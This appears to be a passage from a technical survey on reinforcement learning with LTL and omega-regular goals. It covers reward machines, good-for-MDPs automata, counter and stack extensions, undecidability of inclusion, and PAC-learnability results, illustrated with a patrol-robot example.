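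Goals that require something to happen infinitely often are harder, because the average reward depends on how often it happens. Suppose the robot can always enter the east wing, where a round takes 100 steps. A round in the west wing takes only four steps, but half of the robot's attempts to enter lock it out for good. The patrol machine gives an average reward of 0.01 in the east wing and an expected average of 0.125 for trying the west wing. The robot therefore tries the west wing, even though it could patrol the east wing with certainty.

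Larger rewards for slow rounds would only postpone the problem. During a long enough gap between visits, a finite machine that reads only labels repeats a cycle of states, and the average reward moves towards the average of that cycle. Rare visits then earn almost the same as no visits. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no such machine works for G F b in every MDP. They left open whether a machine could work if it also read the robot's states and actions, and so could differ between buildings.

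*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that all omega-regular goals can be compiled into reward machines. Such a machine still needs memory. If a robot must visit a petrol station exactly once and can then idle forever, a memoryless reward gives the same average to a robot that idles without ever going there. This happens even when the probabilities are known.

The positive construction uses accepting end components of the product of MDP and automaton that contain only one action per state. Rewarding every step inside any accepting end component would not work, because the robot can stay in one without satisfying the goal. In the patrol building, for example, it could move back and forth between the corridor and A. One of the single-action components in the patrol product prescribes "left" when waiting for A and "right" when waiting for B. Only runs that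 eventually commit to such a component get an average reward of 1.

A slow patrol then earns as much reward as a fast one, which removes the west wing's advantage. The full construction requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities, not even which of them are zero. However, the machine depends on the building's states and actions, so an engineer cannot reuse one patrol machine in every building.

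### Good-for-MDPs automata and learning without restarts

A reward machine based on a nondeterministic automaton leaves some transitions undetermined. The agent usually chooses these transitions through extra actions, which is safe if the automaton is good for MDPs.

Formally, an automaton is good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the highest probability that the robot's labels satisfy the goal equals the highest probability of an accepting run when the policy also makes the automaton's choices step by step. Every omega-regular property has a Büchi automaton that meets this condition.

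Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use such automata to learn in a single uninterrupted run. Most earlier methods return the agent to its starting point every so often, which a robot on permanent duty may be unable to do. Their algorithm makes three assumptions:

- the MDP is communicating, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state;
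- the automaton is good for MDPs;
- the goal is an absolute liveness property, meaning that putting any finite history in front of a successful run gives another successful run.

The original patrol problem violates the first and third assumptions, because room C has no exit and one visit to C permanently breaks the rule G ¬c. Two changes make the problem satisfy the assumptions. First, a technician returns the robot from C to the dock, and the robot can also reach the dock from the corridor. Second, the goal becomes G F a ∧ G F b ∧ F G ¬c, which allows a finite number of visits to C. Under these assumptions, the best probability of success is always 0 or 1, because if the robot can succeed from some state, it can always reach that state.

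This explains why a machine that reads only labels is enough here, despite the negative result for G F b. The proof of that result relies on a risky choice with a permanent penalty, like the west wing, and a communicating MDP has no such choice. If the robot can succeed with certainty, rewarding a faster patrol more does no harm.

The product of the MDP and the automaton may contain traps even if the MDP has none. An automaton for "eventually always a, or eventually never a" commits to one of the two options and cannot switch. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state but does not move the robot. The reward is 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset and 0 otherwise.

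The penalty c has to outweigh any reward the agent could collect by resetting repeatedly. Let p be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among policies that keep resetting and use no memory beyond the product state. If c is below −1/p, all of these policies have a negative average reward, while never resetting gives at least 0. For example, if each of them resets at least once every 200 steps on average, any c below −200 is enough. A policy with the highest average reward then stops resetting and, if success is possible, accepts infinitely often.

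Kazemi and colleagues combine this with Differential Q-learning, which learns a table of relative values and an estimate of the best average. It converges to an optimal policy under standard conditions on step sizes and exploration, given a suitable c. The bound on c depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so this method also has a parameter to tune. The restriction to policies without extra memory also matters, because a policy with memory for F G a could stay in A for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. Its average would equal that of staying in A, but it would never settle on an accepting run.

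Kazemi and colleagues tested the methods on ten small MDPs, first without letting any method restart the robot. They sampled 200 parameter settings for each method and MDP and trained each setting for ten million steps. On many of the MDPs, no setting of the two earlier methods, one by Hahn and co-authors and the other by Bozkurt and co-authors, produced a successful policy. On every MDP, at least one setting of the new method succeeded with probability 1, although other settings failed.

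In the second test, the earlier methods could restart the robot and all parameters were tuned by hand. The table gives training times in seconds for four of the ten MDPs.

| MDP | States | States in product | Kazemi, no restarts | Hahn, restarts | Bozkurt, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
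| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest of the three methods on three of the ten examples and the slowest on another three, including the two largest. Most examples worked with a reset penalty of 1, but *adverse* needed 150. The products were only about 2.5 to 7 times as large as the MDPs, so these tests give little evidence of how the method handles formulas with huge automata.

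The method can also optimize a second objective, such as low energy use, among the policies that satisfy the goal. An exact optimum may need infinite memory. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step at the charger but must visit A infinitely often, and each visit takes two steps that earn no reward. Staying at the charger for k steps between visits gives an average of k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198 and below 1 for every fixed k. A policy that keeps increasing k averages exactly 1. The algorithm learns a finite-memory policy within any chosen ε of the optimum. In seven case studies, its policies always satisfied the temporal goal, and their average rewards were at most about 0.1 below the best possible.

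### Adding counters, stacks and variables

An ordinary reward machine, like any finite automaton, cannot check that the robot has visited A at least as often as B. Three extensions add unbounded memory.

In 2023, Bester and co-authors introduced counting reward automata, whose transitions can change counters and test them for zero. The example needs one counter, which goes up in A and down in B. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines reward machines with a stack, where the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. A stack suits a task in which a robot must find something in a maze and return by the same path. The machine stores each move on the way in and, on the way out, requires the robot to make the opposite of the move at the top of the stack.

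The third extension uses the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a language for checking the events of a running program. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) turns RML specifications into reward machines. A specification can store a value from an event and use it later. For example, it can store the 3 from "move 3 steps north" and later require 3 steps south. The machine's state is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, including all stored values.

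| Machine | Goals it can express | Growth of the policy table in an episode of n steps |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward machine | regular | fixed factor |
| pushdown, policy sees the whole stack | deterministic context-free | up to exponential in n |
| pushdown, policy sees the top k symbols | deterministic context-free | at most about gᵏ for g stack symbols, whatever n is |
| two or more counters | everything a computer program can check | at least exponential in n for some goals |
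| RML | all regular goals and some beyond, exact class unknown | depends on the goal, possibly infinite without a limit on n |

A single counter is weaker than a stack, but two counters are stronger because they can simulate any program. They are still an inefficient way to store a path, because a counting automaton has to encode each path as a different number. With four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks of up to 20 moves. A policy that uses only the top symbol distinguishes five cases, including the empty stack, and the top symbol is all the robot needs on the way back. In other tasks, the symbols below it may matter. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top k symbols are enough, but in practice it requires a limit on the size of the stack.

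The experiments show the effect of table size. In a 5 × 5 maze, the agents that saw either the whole stack or only its top symbol learned to find the treasure and retrace their path. In 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes, only the agent that saw just the top symbol did. An agent with a counting automaton and ordinary Q-learning succeeded only in the smallest maze, and one that also used counterfactual updates failed in all three. The time limit on episodes also affected the comparison, because encoding the path took exponentially many counter operations. On a task from the original work on counting automata, where the agent had to match the number of C's to the number of A's, the counting agent with counterfactual updates did about as well as the best stack agent.

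A stack also helped agents complete tasks longer than those in training. On a 20 × 20 grid, agents trained with four deliveries completed eight in tests, provided they used separate policies for subtasks. In a continuous environment, an agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to their parities in reverse order. With the reward machine's state as input, it learned this within about 20 training episodes on the larger of two maps. A recurrent neural network, which had its own memory but no access to the machine, did not learn the task on that map.

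Donnelly and colleagues tested RML on a grid where one cell shows a number N from 1 to 10. The agent must then visit B and C and finally observe D exactly N times. The RML agent learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed for N above 3, but only because the experimenters had built them for numbers up to 3. The result therefore shows how much easier the RML specification is to write, but does not measure which agent learns better. For numbers up to 3, the counting agent with counterfactual updates was the fastest.

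Donnelly and colleagues also compare RML with a counting automaton on the rule "go to C if A occurred fewer than M times, otherwise go to D". They count a constant number of branches for RML and M branches for the automaton, which can test a counter only for zero. A counter that starts at M and counts down to 0 would avoid the extra branches, since the robot should go to D exactly when the counter is at 0. The claimed advantage therefore depends on how the engineer designs the automaton.

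Another experiment shows why the policy needs the machine's state as an input. An earlier system used the same RML specifications but gave the agent only the rewards. Whether moving to C succeeded then depended on events the agent could not see, and the agent failed to learn the task reliably even with N fixed at 1.

### Running a machine and predicting what it will do

Even a machine with two counters is easy to run, because the program only has to store the current state and two numbers and update them when a label arrives. In an episode of fixed length, the machine can reach only finitely many configurations, so tabular learning works in principle. If episodes have no length limit, the table may be infinite and the usual convergence guarantee no longer applies.

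Questions about *all* future behaviour, however, can be undecidable. Suppose an environment has one state and one action, and its reward machine simulates a two-counter program, one command per step. The machine outputs 0 until the program halts and 1 at every step from then on. The learner can run it for any number of steps, but a run of zeros, however long, does not in general show whether a 1 will follow. Deciding whether the only policy ever earns a nonzero reward is the halting problem for two-counter programs.

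Discounting makes an approximate answer possible. With γ = 0.99, all rewards after the first 917 steps add up to less than 0.01, so simulating that many steps gives the value to within 0.01. Whether the value is exactly 0 remains undecidable. With average reward, the value is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not, so even a rough approximation would solve the halting problem.

A stack is less problematic in this respect. An algorithm can decide whether at least one sequence of labels leads a pushdown machine to a reward, because it can decide whether a pushdown automaton accepts at least one word.

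### Comparing two reward machines

An engineer who simplifies a reward machine may want to know whether the new machine ever gives more reward than the old one. This is an inclusion problem. Because ordinary reward machines are deterministic, an algorithm can solve it by combining the two machines and subtracting one reward from the other, as with deterministic weighted automata. For averages and discounted sums, this takes polynomial time in the size of the combined machine, even for discount factors such as 0.9, for which inclusion between nondeterministic automata is an open problem.

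Suppose the engineer replaces the patrol machine with a one-state machine that outputs 1 on every visit to B. The combined machine has three states. The new reward is never lower than the old one, but it is higher on a cycle in which the robot moves between the corridor and B without visiting A. The check finds this loophole before any training, and combining the machines with a map of the building would show whether the robot can exploit it.

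Unbounded memory makes inclusion undecidable even if both machines are deterministic and have only one counter each. In the proof, both machines read a claimed record of a run of a program with two counters, x and y. The first machine tracks x with its counter, and outputs 1 at the halt command if the commands are in order and every test of x is correct. The second tracks y, and outputs 1 at the halt command if any test of y was wrong. The first machine outputs more than the second exactly on records that are correct about both counters. Such a record exists if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm for inclusion would also decide whether two-counter programs halt, which is undecidable.

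Inclusion is also undecidable for nondeterministic mean-payoff automata, even without counters. The reward machines that Kazemi and colleagues build from good-for-MDPs automata can be nondeterministic, and no general method can compare the average rewards of nondeterministic machines. The engineer can still compare the omega-regular goals that the machines encode, because inclusion between Büchi automata is decidable.

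## Learning temporal goals from experience in an unknown environment

A reward machine defines what a learner should maximize, but the learner still needs enough experience to find a good policy. With a map of the building and all its transition probabilities, a planner only has to build the product of the map and the automaton and solve a linear program, though this is slow when the automaton is huge. Without the probabilities, the robot has to try its actions and count the outcomes, and a faster computer can't replace those trials. For most temporal goals, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to guarantee a good policy.

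### PAC learning and finite horizons

Learners are usually held to the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard. A learner meets this standard for a goal if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must stay below a bound that depends only on the goal, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Most definitions also require this bound to be polynomial. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because a learner that doesn't know them could not use it to decide when to stop.

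PAC learners exist for discounted rewards and for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H letters of any word determine whether the word satisfies the formula. "Reach A within 20 steps" is finitary, but no part of the patrol goal is. A robot that has avoided C for a million steps can still enter C on the next step, and no finite history determines whether the robot will visit A infinitely often.

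### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose the robot is in a hall and must press one of two buttons at every step. In the first building, the left button moves it to room A with probability p, and the right button moves it to room C with probability p. Otherwise the robot stays in the hall. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. Neither room has an exit, and the goal is F a. In both buildings, pressing the correct button repeatedly succeeds with probability 1.

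Yang and colleagues use a pair of MDPs like this one to derive a lower bound on the number of samples N.

1. For any policy, the chances of success in the two buildings add up to 1. The robot eventually leaves the hall with probability 1, and the press that takes it out leads to A in one building and to C in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is near-optimal in both.
2. Until some press takes the robot out of the hall, its experience follows the same distribution in both buildings. In at least one of them, a learner without such an observation therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of returning a near-optimal policy.
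3. The probability that N presses all have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2 in one of the buildings. Keeping this at or below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

If p is one in a million, the probability that 100,000 presses all have no effect is about 0.90, so the learner fails at least 45% of the time in one of the buildings. For δ = 0.1, it needs at least 1.6 million presses, or at least 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. But over an infinite run the size of p makes no difference, because endlessly pressing the wrong button leads to C with probability 1 for every p above 0.

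The number of states, the number of actions, ε and δ stay the same as p shrinks, so no bound in these quantities alone can hold, polynomial or not. Easier access to the environment doesn't help either, because the proof allows a generative model, which lets the learner sample any action in any state at any time.

The same construction works for every formula that is not finitary. For the patrol goal, the robot repeats the round "A, corridor, B, corridor" and presses one of two buttons after each round. With probability p, one button commits it to this round forever, and the other sends it to C. Repeating the round forever satisfies the formula, but a visit to C can still violate it after any number of rounds. Other formulas have a word that violates them if repeated forever and an ending that satisfies them after any number of repetitions. For F a, that ending is a visit to A. Yang and colleagues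 find these words in the formula's deterministic automaton. If no path connects an accepting cycle and a rejecting cycle in either direction, a bounded number of letters decides the formula, so it is finitary.

For finitary formulas, the automaton reaches a verdict within H steps. The learner can receive a reward of 1 for a favourable verdict and use a known PAC algorithm for finite horizons. The resulting sample bound depends on the number of automaton states, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

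### How existing learners respond to rare transitions

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing learning algorithms, which combine five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three ways of learning from those rewards. One test used the two-action problem above, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until they could estimate the probability of getting within 0.1 of the optimum with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

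For each value of p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The paper describes this growth in required samples as exponential. The proved minimum grows more slowly, in proportion to 1/p. For a success rate of 90%, the minimum is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001. A second test, on a grid with traps where the robot often failed to move, led to the same conclusion.

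These experiments show that the number of samples needed depends on p. They don't show learning fail, because Yang and colleagues chose settings that let all the algorithms converge within 100,000 steps. In practice, a learner that doesn't know p can't tell how far along its learning curve it is.

### Adding knowledge about the environment

A known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities makes PAC learning possible. If the learner knows that every possible outcome of an action has probability at least 0.01, then trying the action 299 times reveals any particular outcome with probability at least 0.95. Brázdil and co-authors used such a limit in 2014 to obtain PAC guarantees for reaching a target.

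*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses a time horizon T long enough that the best policy enters an accepting end component within T steps with nearly the same probability as over an infinite run. The algorithm treats a state as known after enough visits and, when planning, counts reaching an unknown state as a success. The resulting policy is therefore either close to optimal or likely to reach an unknown state within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 3ε of the optimum.

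In this method, the number of samples does not depend directly on the size of the automaton, because the automaton's transitions are already known and the robot has to estimate only the building's probabilities. An automaton of doubly exponential size still slows planning, but it increases the number of samples only if the goal requires a larger T.

Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on an MDP with eight states, using T = 15 and δ = 0.05. It needed 55,321 steps with a permitted error of 0.05 and 274,968 with 0.01. In the second run, the policy was already optimal after 204,468 steps, but the algorithm needed another 70,500 to gather enough evidence to stop.

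Knowing the horizon T is not enough for some goals. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) that the method also requires knowing which transitions are possible. Suppose the robot must avoid C forever and can wait on either of two tiles, one of which has a trapdoor to C that opens one time in a million. A robot on the safe tile is in an accepting end component from the start, so T is 0 no matter how rarely the trapdoor opens. Knowing T therefore doesn't help the robot decide how long to test the tiles.

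Perez and colleagues replace T with the ε-recurrence time, which also accounts for bad policies. It is the smallest number of steps within which, under every memoryless policy on the product, the run visits every state of some final component at least twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, the policy that waits on the trapdoor raises this number to about three million. Given the recurrence time, their algorithm finds a policy within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples polynomial in the recurrence time and the usual parameters. It doesn't require the set of possible transitions as input.

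The guarantee requires many samples even on a small example. Perez and colleagues used a grid in which the robot had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time was 19 steps. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of a state-action pair before the algorithm treats it as known, yet the policy is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the optimum. The program ran for about 40 minutes, and every run they observed produced an optimal policy, so a much smaller number of samples may be enough in practice.

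An engineer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time. On this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Knowing the probability is enough to prove that learning is possible, but a limit calculated this way is too large to give a practical stopping time.

When such assumptions hold, better access to samples can still make learning more efficient. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal sample bounds for constrained recurrence goals when a generative model is available.

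### Convergence without a deadline

A learner doesn't need such knowledge if it doesn't have to finish by a known time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved that optimal policies for all omega-regular goals are learnable in the limit. Its method compiles the goal into an average-reward machine, then approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. The convergence proof makes no assumptions about the structure of the MDP, but it gives no bound on how long the learner takes to reach a good policy.

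*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works with the transition probabilities directly. Its algorithm learns to reach a target, and known constructions reduce other LTL goals to this case. At stage k, it runs a PAC learner with ε, δ and the guessed smallest transition probability all set to 1/2ᵏ.

Early guesses may be too high, which makes the results unreliable. Once the guess is at or below the true minimum, the guarantee holds at every stage. Only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies exist, so a fixed gap separates the best ones from the next best. When ε falls below this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

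This is stronger than the regret-free guarantee that Majumdar and co-authors proved in 2025, which Palasamudram and colleagues note still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. But the learner can't tell when it has stopped making mistakes. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 on. If it is one in a billion, the guess is low enough only from stage 30 on, and the experience up to stage 20 may look the same in both cases. An owner deciding today whether to deploy the robot therefore has no guarantee about the current policy.

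### Discounting and continuity

Changing the goal is another way to make it learnable. In discounted LTL, G₀.₉₉ ¬c has value 1 − 0.99ⁿ if the robot first enters C at step n, and 1 if it never does. Waiting on the trapdoor tile has an expected value of about 0.9999, compared with 1 for the safe tile. For any ε above 0.0001 or so, both choices are within ε of optimal, so the learner doesn't have to find out which tile is safe. In plain LTL, the trapdoor tile has a value of 0, because the robot falls into C with probability 1.

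Alur and colleagues used this insensitivity to design a PAC algorithm for all discounted LTL formulas whose discount factors are below 1. The algorithm uses the same horizon as near-optimal planning in a known MDP, about log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest discount factor. It records the labels seen up to that horizon and passes the problem to a finite-horizon learner.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises the argument to any goal that assigns a number to each infinite run. A goal is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every such goal is PAC-learnable if the learner's only limit is the number of samples. If a program can also approximate the value of a run to any chosen precision, an algorithm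 can calculate H and carry out the learning.

The proof replaces everything after step H with an arbitrary fixed continuation, which changes no value by more than ε. The result applies to reward machines with discounted rewards and to geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. It also covers Bozkurt and co-authors' translation of LTL with two discount factors, if those factors are fixed. The learner can then come close to the best discounted reward, but choosing suitable factors remains difficult.

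Continuity also explains why only finitary LTL formulas are learnable. An LTL formula has value 0 or 1 on each run, so two values that differ by less than 1 are equal. Uniform continuity with ε = 1/2 therefore means that the first H steps of a run decide the formula, which is the definition of finitary.

For goals that LTL cannot express, continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a goal worth 0 on the word abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep growing, and 1 on every other word. The goal is not continuous, because a run can follow this word for any number of steps before departing from it. Yang and colleagues call all policies equally good, but a policy with unlimited memory can produce the word and score 0. The goal is still learnable, because any memoryless policy has probability 0 of producing the word and is therefore optimal.

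### What the goal loses

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the formula more like "forever". With λ = 0.999999, waiting on the trapdoor tile has a value of only about 0.5, so a learner with a small ε has to identify the safe tile. But the horizon for ε = 0.01 rises from 459 steps at λ = 0.99 to about 4.6 million. To choose λ in advance, the engineer would need to know roughly how rare the dangerous transitions are, which is unknown at the start.

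A fixed time limit also makes goals learnable, but it can erase differences between them. Alur and colleagues point out that on finite words, G F a and F G a both require only that a hold at the last step. A robot that has to keep returning to A then has the same goal as one that eventually has to stay there.

Whether such a change is acceptable depends on what the owner needs. If the owner will replace a delivery robot in five years, a risk that matters only after a thousand years may be irrelevant. But if the owner needs the robot never to enter C, a high discounted value doesn't guarantee this, even with a perfect learner.

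Learning and exact planning can also differ in which goals they can handle.

| Goal | Best policy in a known MDP | PAC learning in an unknown MDP |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | computable | only for finitary formulas |
| long-run average reward | computable | impossible in general |
| discounted LTL with one factor | computable | possible |
| discounted LTL with several factors | listed as open in 2023 | possible |

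In the last row, approximate learning is possible although no method for computing an exactly optimal policy was known. Similarly, approximation is easy for discounted sums, but exact inclusion is an open problem for factors such as 0.9. With λ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 10,000 adds less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁷ to the sum. A PAC learner can ignore this amount for any practical ε, but an inclusion algorithm can't, because the amount may determine whether the robot exceeds its allowance.
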